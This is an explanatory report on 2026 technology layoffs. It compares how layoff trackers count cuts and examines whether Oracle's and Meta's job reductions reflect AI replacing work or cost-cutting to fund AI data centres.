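# Technology layoffs in 2026 and the part played by AI

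## How the 196,000 figure is counted, and why other counts differ

By 23 October 2026, TrueUp, a job-search site that keeps a running list of layoffs, had counted 196,349 people affected by layoffs at technology companies worldwide that year. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reported the total and named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the large employers that had cut staff. Many of the companies linked their cuts to artificial intelligence. Some said AI tools let fewer people do the same work, and others said they wanted the money for AI data centres.

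The cuts continue a run of layoffs that began in 2022. *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026) reports an explanation from Roger Lee, a startup founder who has recorded technology layoffs since the start of the pandemic. In 2020, people went online to work, shop and socialize, and technology firms hired to keep up. Low interest rates in 2021 gave them cheap capital to fund the hiring. Both trends reversed in early 2022. Startups made most of the cuts at first, and the largest companies followed from late that year.

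Lee's site, Layoffs.fyi, is one of several layoff trackers, databases that add up layoffs from news reports, company statements and official notices. Their counts differ, sometimes even on whether layoffs are rising or falling. Layoffs.fyi's count for 2026 had passed its total for all of 2025 by early September, while TrueUp's was running slightly behind 2025 by late October.

### What goes into the number

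Gonzales warns that the total of 196,349 includes reductions that employers have announced but may not have carried out, and that it covers everyone who works at a technology company, not only engineers. IANS's *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (2026) describes layoffs in the Uber division that handles human resources, recruitment and office facilities, amounting to 23% of that unit but under 1% of the company's roughly 34,000 employees. These are technology layoffs by the trackers' definition. The hundreds of IT staff whom General Motors cut in May are harder to classify, because their employer makes cars.

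A layoff is a dismissal made because the employer is removing the job, not because of the worker's conduct. When Meta said in April that it would cut about 8,000 jobs and close 6,000 open roles, only the 8,000 were layoffs, since nobody held the other 6,000 jobs. An announced cut is a reduction that an employer says it will make. It may take months, happen in another country or never reach its full size. PayPal announced in May that it would eliminate about 4,760 roles over two to three years, according to IANS. If a tracker records the whole plan at once, its 2026 total includes some dismissals that will not happen until 2028 or 2029, if at all.

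Headcount is the number of people a company employs on a given date. It can fall without layoffs through attrition, when people leave and the company does not replace them. It can also hold steady through large layoffs if the company is hiring elsewhere. Trackers add up departures without subtracting new hires, which is one reason their totals may not show how much the industry shrank. *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* (James, 2026) reported that technology led other American industries in both announced layoffs and hiring in May.

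Severance is the pay a dismissed worker gets on leaving, so a layoff usually costs a company money before it saves any. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, which for these companies in 2026 mainly means data centres and AI chips. Layoffs and capital spending are connected in cases like Oracle's, where Helhoski and VanderKnyff describe the layoffs as a way to fund AI infrastructure.

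### Three trackers

Most press coverage in 2026 drew on TrueUp, Layoffs.fyi or Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Challenger is an American firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work, and it publishes a monthly report on job cuts in every industry.

| Tracker | What it covers | Where the data come from | Count for 2026 | Count for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueUp | People laid off, or included in announced cuts, at technology companies worldwide | Reported layoffs and announced reductions | 196,349 by 23 October | About 246,000 in the full year |
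| Layoffs.fyi | Employees laid off at technology companies worldwide | Press reports, company announcements and other verified evidence | 123,305 at 289 companies by 2 September | 122,606 at 278 companies in the full year |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Cuts announced by US-based employers in its technology category | Employers' announcements | 178,450 through November | 153,536 through November |

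The Layoffs.fyi row comes from *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The Challenger row comes from *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's own summary of its November data.

Lee's method is the most cautious. He adds a layoff to Layoffs.fyi only if the media have reported it, the company has announced it or it has been verified in some other way, and each entry links to its source. He leaves out rumours and warns that the result is "likely an undercount". The database has recorded more than 4,400 layoffs at more than 2,900 companies since March 2020. TrueUp also counts tech layoffs worldwide, but its total is much larger, which suggests that it has looser criteria for including layoffs, defines the industry more broadly, or both.

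Challenger's report counts announcements of corporate layoffs, as CME Group (2026) defines it. The figures are not seasonally adjusted, so each month is best compared with the same month a year earlier. The report covers only employers based in the United States, so it excludes layoffs at Ericsson in Sweden and ASML in the Netherlands, both of which appear in Lee's data.

The counts also differ in which employers they treat as technology companies. Lee's published method doesn't define the term, and the entries apply it broadly. Besides software and chip firms, they include Lucid Motors (electric cars), Zomato (food delivery), Etsy (an online craft market) and Zillow (property listings). TrueUp also seems to use a broad definition. Challenger sorts employers into 30 industries, with separate categories for FinTech, Media and Retail, so it presumably counts a payments company such as PayPal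 or Block under FinTech rather than in its technology total.

That classification affects the trend. FinTech employers announced 15,034 cuts through November, up 254% from a year earlier, which implies a little over 4,200 in the same months of 2025. Technology cuts alone rose 16%, but adding FinTech brings the total to about 193,500 and the rise to roughly 23%. The difference comes only from which heading a few payments companies are counted under.

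Smaller trackers add less independent evidence than their number might suggest. A tally by TradingPlatforms, a website that compares brokers, draws on TrueUp, TechCrunch's list and the advance notices of mass layoffs that larger US employers must file, according to ITEdgeNews' *enterprise tech layoffs hit 13000 in 2026 as servicenow cuts deep* (2026). Agreement between its total and TrueUp's would therefore be unsurprising. Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026) charts data from SkillSyncer, which gathers its own entries from company statements, securities filings, news outlets and LinkedIn. But SkillSyncer leaves out layoffs that employers gave only as a percentage, so it must miss some.

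Some reports also mix figures from different trackers. .TECH's *Tech is shedding jobs faster than last year* (2026) gives a total of 126,488 people, taken from Layoffs.fyi in August, alongside a rate of 763 people a day, compared with 674 a day in 2025. Those rates cannot come from Layoffs.fyi, whose 2025 total works out at 336 a day. The 674 figure is TrueUp's rate for that year.

### Ahead of 2025 or behind it

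The simplest way to compare a part-year with a full year is to divide by days. TrueUp's count of 196,349 people over the 296 days from 1 January to 23 October 2026 comes to about 663 a day. For 2025, Index.dev (2026), a recruitment company's blog, gives 245,953 people in 783 separate layoffs, which matches TrueUp's rounded total and comes to 674 people a day. On this measure, 2026 was running about 2% slower than 2025.

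TrueUp's daily average was higher earlier in the year. In mid-June, *The AI layoff wave is becoming a powder keg* (Loizos, 2026) cited the tracker's count as nearly 150,000 people, or 974 a day, 44% faster than in 2025. By August, AlgeriaTech (2026) reported 174,721 people, or 787 a day, 17% faster than in 2025. All three comparisons are correct for their dates, because the big cuts came early and the quiet weeks that followed lowered the average.

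Comparing ten months of 2026 with the average for all of 2025 would mislead if the 2025 layoffs had bunched at one end of the year, but the evidence suggests that they did not, or not by much. Salesforce Ben (2026) notes that Lee's count for 2025 passed 100,000 in late October. That was a little over 80% of the year's final total, reached when a little over 80% of the year had gone. Challenger's 2025 data lean somewhat towards the second half. The daily comparison is therefore probably sound as a rough guide, but a gap of 11 people a day is too small to be meaningful, so TrueUp's October figure supports only the conclusion that 2026 was about level with 2025.

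Layoffs.fyi shows a larger increase over 2025 than TrueUp does. It counted 123,305 people by 2 September, or 503 a day, about 50% above its 2025 average. Part of the difference comes from the date, since a count ending in early September includes less of the slowdown. But TrueUp's increase over 2025 was already down to 17% in August, so the date can't explain all of it. The rest seems to come from the trackers' totals for 2025. TrueUp counted twice as many people as Layoffs.fyi for that year, but only about 1.4 times as many for 2026 as of early August. Layoffs.fyi is therefore comparing 2026 with a relatively low 2025 total, which makes its increase larger.

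Challenger's count of technology cuts was also higher in 2026 than in 2025, but the gap narrowed over the year. HR Dive (2026) reported 139,156 cuts in the first half, up 83% on the first half of 2025. The year-to-date increase had fallen to 21% by the end of October, according to Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (2026), and to 16% by the end of November. Subtracting the first-half totals shows that technology employers announced about 39,300 cuts from July to November, roughly half the 77,300 or so announced in the same months of 2025. The 2026 total remained higher only because of the large number of cuts in the first half.

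Even so, technology accounted for 26% of the job cuts American employers announced through November, more than any other industry. Employers in all industries announced 692,510 cuts in that period, 41% fewer than a year earlier, Blumenfeld reports. Much of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped 92% after very heavy cuts in 2025.

### The year month by month

Press reports don't give a complete monthly series for any tracker, but most of TrueUp's can be rebuilt by subtraction. In mid-May, CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) gave a year-to-date total of just over 135,700, with almost 50,000 in March, about 18,600 in April and nearly 16,000 so far in May. That leaves about 51,000 for January and February together, a period that includes Amazon's announcement of 16,000 cuts on 28 January.

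The often-quoted figure of nearly 29,000 layoffs in May comes from Lee's Layoffs.fyi. IANS gives the exact count as 28,889, up from 10,577 in May 2025. TrueUp's own totals suggest a similar number. They rose from about 120,000 people before May began to nearly 150,000 by early June, so TrueUp must have added about 30,000 in May. *2026 Layoffs Tracker* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts TrueUp's total at nearly 160,000 in late June.

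| Period in 2026 | TrueUp, worldwide | Challenger, US-based technology employers |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | About 51,000 | About 33,300 |
| March | Almost 50,000 | 18,720 |
| April | About 18,600 | 33,361 |
| May | About 30,000 | 38,242 |
| June | About 10,000 (to the 26th) | About 15,500 |
| July to October | About 36,000 (26 June to 23 October) | About 32,300 |
| November | – | 6,949 |

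The rounded figures are differences between published totals, so they also include any older layoffs that a tracker added late. The Challenger figure for March comes from Bloomberg Government's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026), and the figure for May comes from James.

The two columns move in opposite directions between March and April, probably because of Oracle. TrueUp counted 30,000 Oracle layoffs in March, whereas Helhoski and VanderKnyff date them to 6 April. Challenger cannot have included that many in March, because its total for the technology sector that month was 18,720. Without Oracle, TrueUp's March count is about 20,000, close to Challenger's.

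Layoffs slowed from June. TrueUp added about 360 people a day to its count between early June and about 10 August, then about 290 a day until 23 October, which is well under half its daily average for 2025. Cuts continued in October at eBay, Netflix and the games publisher Electronic Arts. If the late-summer and early-autumn pace held to the end of December, TrueUp's total for 2026 would be near 216,000, around 12% below its 2025 total.

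The number of separate layoffs tells a slightly different story from the number of people. TrueUp had recorded 363 layoffs by early June and 520 by August. That is about 2.4 a day before June and 2.3 a day afterwards, which is hardly a change. The average size did change, from over 400 people to fewer than 160. Companies went on laying people off about as often as before, in other words, and what stopped over the summer was the run of very large cuts. (If TrueUp went back over the summer and filled in small layoffs from the spring, some of this contrast is an artefact.)

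### How few companies make the total

Very large cuts make up so much of the total that a handful of employers can determine whether a year's count is high or low. In the Layoffs.fyi data that Free Press Journal published in early September, Oracle accounted for close to 21,000 people, Amazon for 17,267, Dell for 11,000 and Meta for 10,400. Those four companies make up 48% of the total, and adding Microsoft, with about 4,800, brings the share to more than half. PayPal, Block and Cisco had each cut about 4,000 or more, which brings the share for all eight companies to about 62%. The other 281 companies on the list averaged fewer than 170 each.

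This makes the totals sensitive to an error in any one large entry, as Oracle again shows. Lee counted close to 21,000 layoffs there by September, near the fall in headcount in Oracle's own filings, while TrueUp counted 30,000 in the spring. SkillSyncer counted 30,254, about 61% of its March total. If TrueUp still used the higher number in October, replacing it with the lower one would reduce its total to about 187,000 and its daily rate to 633, which is 6% below the 2025 rate instead of 2%.

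Something similar appears to have happened at Layoffs.fyi. Its running total fell from 126,488 people in August to 123,305 on 2 September, while the number of companies rose from 274 to 289. A cumulative count can fall only if somebody has revised an existing entry downwards. Oracle's entry is the obvious candidate, though the totals alone do not prove it.

The revision also makes it unclear when 2026 overtook 2025. AlgeriaTech reported that this had happened by 6 August, when the list stood at 125,759 people. In the revised data, 2026 was only 699 people ahead four weeks later. The same article repeated a full-year projection of about 210,000, the total if the pace up to 6 August continued through December. The same calculation from the 2 September total gives about 184,000. Such projections are of very little use for 2026 because the biggest cuts came in the first five months.

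### 2026 beside earlier years

It is safest to compare years using a single tracker, and Lee's covers the longest period. The 2023 figure comes from IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), and the 2022 figure comes from Salesforce Ben.

| Year | People laid off (Layoffs.fyi) | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 165,269 | – |
| 2023 | 262,682 | – |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 |
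| 2025 | 122,606 | 278 |
| 2026, to 2 September | 123,305 | 289 |

Layoffs peaked in 2023, when companies were undoing their pandemic hiring and most did not yet have an AI product that could plausibly replace staff. The total for eight months of 2026 was less than half the 2023 total. Layoffs had fallen by 2025 to the lowest total of the four years, so a headline announcing that 2026 has beaten the previous year is based on a comparison with a low figure.

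The average company on the list cut about 280 people in 2024, about 440 in 2025 and about 430 in 2026, while the number of companies making cuts fell by roughly half. This is consistent with big, profitable employers accounting for more of the total and struggling startups for less.

Salesforce Ben wrote in August that 2026 might still pass 2024 and perhaps 2022. Passing 2024 would have taken another 29,600 layoffs in the last four months of the year, or about 250 a day. Lee's total grew much more slowly from early June to early September. Even with 9,000 people added back for a possible Oracle revision, it rose by about 175 a day. At that pace, 2026 would end above 2025 but below every other year in the table.

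## Oracle: 21,000 fewer employees during a data-centre build-out

Oracle, a Texas company that sells databases, business software and cloud computing, accounts for more of the 2026 layoff totals than any other employer, though the trackers' counts for it differ by about 9,000 people. It had about 162,000 employees at the end of May 2025 and about 141,000 a year later, a fall of 13%. Over the same twelve months, its capital spending was $55.7 billion, mainly to expand its data centres, and it sold $43 billion of bonds. It also told investors that its own use of AI had reduced its workforce.

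These facts fit two explanations of the layoffs. AI may have taken over work the dismissed employees did, or Oracle may have cut its payroll to help pay for the data centres it is building for AI customers. Both explanations can be partly tested against the company's published accounts.

### From the 2025 plan to the September 2026 layoffs

Oracle's fiscal 2026 ran from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026. In a quarterly report in September 2025, Oracle referred to a Fiscal 2026 Restructuring Plan. In such a plan, managers approve a set of cuts and estimate the cost, which is mostly severance. The first estimate was up to $1.6 billion. *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026) reports that layoffs had already begun that summer.

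By early March 2026, the press was reporting that Oracle planned thousands more cuts. Fortune (2026), previewing the company's quarterly results on 9 March, put job cuts first among the issues facing investors and also cited heavy borrowing and negative cash flow. Oracle's shares had fallen about 20% since the start of the year. The company then raised the estimated cost of its restructuring plan to $2.1 billion (CRN, *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth*, 2026).

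Staff in the United States, India, Canada and Mexico began receiving mass layoff notices by email before the working day had properly started, according to The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* (2026). Helhoski and VanderKnyff date these layoffs to 6 April, but Millward and Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026) put them in March.

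In August, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs* relayed a report that some teams would lose a double-digit percentage of their staff. On 11 September Oracle added $700 million to the plan, taking it to around $2.8 billion, and the next round began the following Monday. Oracle emailed employees that "today is your last working day" and cited a broader organizational change (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*). It did not disclose how many people it had dismissed, and it kept hiring for AI and data-centre roles (Hale, 2026, *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring*).

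### Which jobs went, and where

Oracle has not published a list of the roles it removed. After the September round, Millward read dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who identified themselves as former employees. They included engineers and customer success staff, who help clients use products they have bought. Some had worked on NetSuite, Oracle's business software for smaller firms, or at Cerner, a health-software company Oracle had acquired. Others came from Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the fast-growing unit that rents out computing power. Indian press reports on the earlier cuts named a similar range of units, including databases, business applications, health and administration. The LinkedIn posts show how widely the layoffs reached, but they are a poor guide to each group's share of the cuts, because some kinds of worker are more likely to post than others.

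Severance costs are a better guide. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, divides the $1.8 billion charged to the plan by the end of May among the company's businesses. Cloud and software accounted for $659 million, services such as consulting for $307 million and hardware for $78 million. The remaining $760 million, or 42%, was outside these three businesses. Most of it presumably went to people in research and development or general administration, because Oracle does not assign those departments' costs to any one business.

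That division is close to the make-up of the workforce. Research and administration employed 54,000 of the 141,000 people who remained, or 38%. Services employed 24% and took 17% of the cost, which may only mean that its staff earn less. A programme aimed at the jobs that AI does best would probably have produced a more lopsided pattern. (Costs are an imperfect stand-in for people, and AI could have affected several departments at once.)

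About 92,000 of the remaining employees, or 65%, worked outside the United States. Oracle says it hires in countries where skilled workers cost less. It sent termination emails to employees in India, among other places, and also cut jobs in Romania. It has not said how many people it laid off in India, and its annual report has no count of layoffs by country.

### Why the totals range from 21,000 to 30,000

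News reports in March put the number of people who got the email at between 10,000 and 30,000, according to Engadget. TrueUp used the upper figure, which is the highest in circulation. Oracle does not appear to have announced its own total, which may be why Challenger's count had no comparable jump in March.

Another tally stood at 25,254 by August, but that number is probably less exact than it looks. SkillSyncer's figure of 30,254 ends in the same three digits, so each may be a round press estimate plus the same separately counted group of 254.

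The fall of 21,000 comes from Oracle, but it measures the change in headcount, which depends on more than layoffs. Leaving aside any businesses bought or sold, the relationship is:

layoffs = fall in headcount + people hired − people who left by choice

Oracle's annual report gives neither hires nor voluntary departures, so the fall in headcount doesn't show how many people it laid off. Suppose that 13,000 employees, or 8% of the starting workforce, resigned or retired during the year. Oracle would then have laid off 13,000 people if it hired 5,000, and 21,000 if it hired 13,000. Layoffs would have reached 30,000 only if it hired 22,000. A shrinking company usually replaces only some of those who resign, which would put layoffs below 21,000, but Oracle was also recruiting for data centres, which would raise the number. Because Oracle rounds both headcounts to roughly the nearest thousand,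 the true fall could be anywhere from about 20,000 to 22,000.

Timing probably matters more. Seven of the twelve months in Oracle's financial year fell in 2025, so the 21,000 includes people who left in the summer and autumn of 2025 and excludes everyone dismissed in September 2026. Layoffs.fyi's entry of close to 21,000 for 2026 looks like this headcount figure. If so, it assigns a whole year's decline to the five months from January to May.

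The severance charges give some idea of how large that error could be. CRN reports that Oracle recorded $982 million of restructuring expenses in the nine months to the end of February, of which only $156 million came in the last three. Subtracting from the full-year figure leaves the following pattern:

| Period | Restructuring charge | Share of the year's total |
|---|---|---|
| June to November 2025 | About $826 million | 46% |
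| December 2025 to February 2026 | $156 million | 9% |
| March to May 2026 | About $820 million | 45% |

Oracle had therefore recorded more than half of the year's cost before the March emails went out. If layoffs totalled 21,000 and cost the same per person throughout the year, Oracle laid off a little under 10,000 people in the spring round, around the bottom of the range reported in the press.

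This estimate could easily be too low. Accounting rules let a company record some severance once it is probable and measurable, which can be before employees are told, so part of the earlier charge may cover people who got the March emails. Severance also tends to rise with salary, so a round concentrated in India, where pay is lower, would have removed more people per dollar. Even so, 30,000 layoffs in the spring would imply an average charge of only about $27,000 each, against $86,000 for each job in the year's net decline. The 30,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the accounts unless most of those people worked in low-wage countries or Oracle had recorded much of their severance earlier.

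At the same $86,000 a person, the $700 million that Oracle added in September would cover roughly 8,000 more departures.

### What Oracle wrote about AI

Oracle's statement about AI and its workforce appears in the risk factors section of its annual report, where it warns investors about what could go wrong. Under a heading about the disruption restructurings can cause, Oracle first lists ordinary reasons for adjusting its workforce, including new management, product changes, performance problems, shifts in strategy and acquisitions. It then adds that "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations have resulted" in workforce reductions, and may continue to do so.

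This is more informative than most risk factors, which tend to concern things that might happen, because Oracle was telling its shareholders that AI had already reduced its staff. But Oracle did not say how large the reduction was, name the jobs or tools involved, or link the statement to any particular round of layoffs.

In the report's notes to the accounts, Oracle says the restructuring plan is meant to bring strategic change and greater efficiency, partly by adopting AI in certain functions. In their discussion of the year's results, Oracle's managers say most of the plan's initiatives supported the company's emphasis on cloud products. They add that investment in those products, including cloud infrastructure, offset some of the savings.

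Some coverage went further than the filing. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) said the filing "explicitly blames AI" and called it the most candid admission yet that AI was replacing jobs at scale. Oracle admitted that AI had replaced some jobs but did not say how many. Engadget's headline, which called AI one of the reasons for the cuts, is closer to what Oracle wrote.

### What the accounts show about AI doing the work

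The accounts for the year of the layoffs record a company that was growing and borrowing at the same time.

| | Year to 31 May 2025 | Year to 31 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at year end | About 162,000 | About 141,000 |
| Revenue | $57.4 billion | $67.4 billion |
| Restructuring expense | $0.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Cash from operations | $20.8 billion | $32.0 billion |
| Capital spending | $21.2 billion | $55.7 billion |
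| Free cash flow | −$0.4 billion | −$23.7 billion |
| Debt at year end | $92.6 billion | $129.5 billion |
| Interest expense | $3.6 billion | $4.6 billion |

The table is weak evidence that AI did the work of the employees who left. Revenue rose 17% while the workforce shrank 13%, so revenue per employee rose about 35%, from $354,000 to $478,000. But most of the new revenue came from renting out computing power. Cloud infrastructure sales rose 77%, to $18.1 billion, and made up more than four-fifths of the growth in cloud revenue. That business earns more by adding buildings and chips, so its revenue per employee would rise even if nobody at Oracle used AI.

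The services business is a better place to look, because it sells people's time. Its revenue rose 10% while its expenses fell slightly, and its employee costs dropped by $54 million. One would expect this if consultants were getting more done with AI tools, but also if Oracle had raised prices or kept its consultants busier. The business also spent $37 million more on outside contractors, so some of the work may have moved to them.

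The evidence from research and development points the other way. The department's employee costs rose by $234 million over the year, a good part of it in share-based pay, even though engineers were among those dismissed and software engineering is among the jobs where AI tools are most useful. Oracle may have replaced many ordinary engineers with fewer expensive ones, or the savings may have come too late to show, since the March layoffs affected only roughly the last two months of the financial year. The accounts for the year to May 2027 should make this clearer.

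### How much the payroll savings could pay for

The first evidence that Oracle wanted the money is its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending), which fell from roughly zero in fiscal 2025 to minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle covered the shortfall mainly by borrowing, and its bond sales came close to the main steps in the restructuring. It sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, the month it reported on the new plan. In February 2026, shortly before the mass layoff notices, it sold another $25 billion of bonds, raised $5 billion from preferred shares and arranged the option to sell up to $20 billion of ordinary shares.

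Oracle has signed leases worth $260 billion, nearly all for data centres, that had not started by the end of May and so did not appear among its debts. The leases run for fifteen to nineteen years. Oracle's capital spending was $28.5 billion in the three months to August 2026, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and Stanciuc reports a forecast of $90 billion to $95 billion for the full year.

Stanciuc also cites analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen, who put the savings from the layoffs at $8 billion to $10 billion a year. That seems too high for the cuts made by May, because it would mean saving between $380,000 and $480,000 for each of the 21,000 people. Oracle's whole research budget, including computers and pay in shares, is about $239,000 for each person in the department, and research staff are probably among its better-paid employees. At that rate, cutting 21,000 people would save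 about $5 billion a year, and even cutting 30,000 would save only about $7 billion.

A saving of $5 billion would pay for about a twentieth of the capital spending that Oracle forecasts for fiscal 2027, too little to have decided whether the data centres went ahead. But it is large compared with some of the costs that the building programme creates. Oracle's interest bill was $4.6 billion, and depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the price of an asset over its useful life, rose by $3.8 billion in a single year as new equipment came into use. Cutting the payroll offsets charges like these and protects profits during construction. Oracle itself credited a 22% rise in adjusted operating income in March to May to revenue growth and to "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter".

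Oracle had ways to raise money other than cutting jobs. The company ended May with $31.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and an unused $10 billion credit line. It had sold none of the $20 billion in ordinary shares, and it paid $5.8 billion in dividends during the year, more than the layoffs were likely to save. Oracle has also said that customers fund most of the equipment for its newest AI contracts, and its annual accounts include $4.6 billion of customer prepayments that serve partly as financing.

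Oracle's signed contracts for future revenue rose from $138 billion to $638 billion in the year, which suggests that demand for the build-out is real, at least on paper. Its older business did much less well. Sales of software licences fell 9%, and revenue from support for existing software grew only 1%, to $19.8 billion, though this was still more than cloud infrastructure brought in. A company in that position might well want fewer people selling and maintaining older products, even if it had enough cash and AI could not do their jobs. This is close to the main reason Oracle's managers gave, but it does not easily explain the cuts inside Oracle Cloud Infrastructure.

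On balance, the accounts support a financial motive more strongly than replacement by AI. They show pressure on cash and profits throughout, and Oracle acknowledges putting some of the savings into its cloud business. The evidence for replacement is one clear statement with no number attached, and some figures from the services business that have other explanations. The two motives can operate together, since a company that needs to lower its costs has more reason to try AI tools and accept imperfect results.

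Separating them would require knowing what happened to each dismissed employee's work. It could have gone to software, colleagues or outside firms, or it could have stopped. Oracle has published nothing on this. Rhos Dyke, who runs a California firm that installs Oracle products, told Millward that the September layoffs could send more work to partners like his.

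## Meta: 8,000 laid off and 7,000 moved to AI work

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, laid off about 8,000 people on 20 May 2026, roughly 10% of its staff, and moved 7,000 others into AI-related jobs the same week. Its revenue was growing by more than 25% a year, and it was spending far more than Oracle on data centres and chips. The case is better documented than Oracle's because Meta announced the size of the cut in advance and a reporter later obtained internal papers describing how much work its managers expected AI to take over.

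### The memo, and the larger plan behind it

Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told staff about the layoffs in a 23 April memo, which Bloomberg published and Meta confirmed. She wrote that the cuts were meant to run the company more efficiently and to "offset the other investments we're making" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *Meta to cut 8,000 jobs, 10% of staff*). The quoted passage does not mention AI, but Meta had no other investment of comparable size. The company also closed 6,000 vacancies.

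Employees in the United States were due 16 weeks' base pay plus two weeks for each year of service, according to The American Bazaar (2026). In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported severance costs of $1.18 billion, or just under $150,000 per person laid off.

Meta's managers had considered much deeper cuts. Press reports in March suggested that the company might lay off 20% or more of its staff (Jungco, 2026, *Meta May Cut Up to 20% of Staff as AI Investments Accelerate*). In August, Katie Paul of Reuters described the plan in detail, drawing on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and on interviews with more than 20 people. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) summarizes her findings. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and senior colleagues drew up the plan in January and called it Project OT, short for Organization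 Transformation. Under the plan, AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small groups of skilled staff would oversee the agents.

Under this plan, many teams might have shrunk by up to 60%. The reduction would come from layoffs, closing vacancies and removing people Meta rated as poor performers. The plan called for two rounds, in May and November. One human-resources executive expected the total to match or exceed the roughly 25% of staff Meta had cut three years earlier.

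Meta confirmed that the project existed and had two stages. It said the 60% figure applied to scenarios for certain teams, not to the whole company. It described the project as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority areas.

Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round on the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoff notices went out. Reuters could not establish why. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, points to anger among staff, many of whom believed they were training their own replacements. The Next Web puts more weight on disappointing technology. According to a June post by Meta's technology chief, code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose 36%.

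Those two percentages measure different kinds of work. A 36% rise would still be a considerable gain if the features were as substantial as before, but a team that loses 60% of its members, shrinking from ten to four for example, needs a 150% rise in output per person to maintain its total output. In July Zuckerberg told staff that the development of AI agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over the previous four months, though he still expected benefits within three to six months.

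By then Zuckerberg had ruled out further layoffs in 2026 and admitted mistakes in the reorganization, as Gupta (2026) reported in June in *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026*. The promise covers only company-wide layoffs in 2026, so Meta could still cut jobs within individual teams or begin a new round in 2027.

### Who went and who moved

Layoff notices for Meta's California headquarters, the Seattle area and other main offices list the job titles of 4,665 people, about 58% of the 8,000 laid off. Business Insider counted them, and 环球网's *Meta 裁员 8000 人，开发岗、管理岗成“重灾区”* (2026) reports the results.

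| Job | People on the notices | Share of those listed |
|---|---|---|
| Managers of all kinds | More than 1,400 | About 30% |
| Software engineers who were not managers | Nearly 1,000 | About 21% |
| Data scientists | 419 | 9% |
| Product managers | 301 | 6% |
| Marketing | Under 100 | Under 2% |
| Sales | Under 50 | About 1% |

Managers almost certainly made up less than 30% of Meta's workforce, since that share would mean one for every two or three other employees, so they were much more likely than others to lose their jobs. Nearly half of the managers on the list supervised software engineers. Project OT would have removed layers of middle management and left each unit head overseeing 30 to 50 people. But Meta had been reducing its number of managers since 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work, so the pattern is only modest evidence that AI replaced them. Meta has since partly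 reversed course. By September, it was asking some engineers in an important AI division whether they would like to lead teams again, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026).

The 7,000 people who moved kept their jobs, so no layoff total includes them. Some were given AI-related work that few of them would have chosen. Meta reassigned engineers to write software puzzles as training examples for AI models, and many of them described the work as rote in internal posts. Klaric reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to such data work, on top of the layoffs. Some of those reassigned had known a particular system best. For the teams they left, the effect was much like a second round of cuts.

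Together the two measures affected about 15,000 people, or 19% of the workforce at the start of the year.

### Headcount before and after

The headcount in Meta's results for the end of June 2026 needs adjusting because it still includes about 8,000 people affected by the May layoffs. Meta expected most of them to leave the count by the end of September.

| Date | Employees | Change on a year earlier |
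|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 78,450 | Up 8% |
| 31 December 2025 | 78,865 | Up 6% |
| 30 June 2026, as published | 75,472 | Down 1% |
| 30 June 2026, without those laid off in May | About 67,500 | Down about 11% |

The September figure comes from Meta's results for that quarter, and the December figure from its full-year results. The adjusted June figure is 14% below December's, a larger fall than the 10% Meta announced, because headcount had already fallen by about 3,400 in the first half of 2026, before the May layoffs affected it.

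Smaller rounds probably account for much of that earlier fall. Jeanfrancois reports in *Meta Layoffs Shake Up Company as AI Reshapes Workforce* that in March, Meta laid off more than a hundred people in recruiting, social media teams and Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division. By early September, Layoffs.fyi had listed 10,400 layoffs at Meta, which leaves about 2,400 outside the May round.

Meta does not publish how many people it hires, but these numbers allow a rough estimate. If those 2,400 people had all left by the end of June, and employees resigned or retired at a rate of 10% a year (about 3,900 in six months), departures would total 6,300. Headcount fell by only 3,400, so Meta would have hired about 2,900 people. This estimate rises and falls with the assumed resignation rate. Either way, Meta seems to have kept recruiting while it prepared the layoffs, though more slowly than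 in 2025, when its headcount grew by around 4,500 even after departures.

### What 8,000 salaries would buy

To compare the layoffs with Meta's capital spending, one has to assume a cost per job. A reasonable figure is $500,000 a year, including salary, shares, benefits and payroll taxes. That is high by the standards of most employers, but Meta's accounts make it plausible. The company's share-based pay in the first half of 2025 works out at about $236,000 a year for each employee. And since somebody with five years' service gets 26 weeks' severance, an average bill of nearly $150,000 suggests a base salary of up to $295,000. (The true average is probably lower, because the bill may include benefits and more generous terms abroad.)

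*Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, October 2026) reports that Meta's latest forecast for 2026 capital spending is $135 billion to $145 billion.

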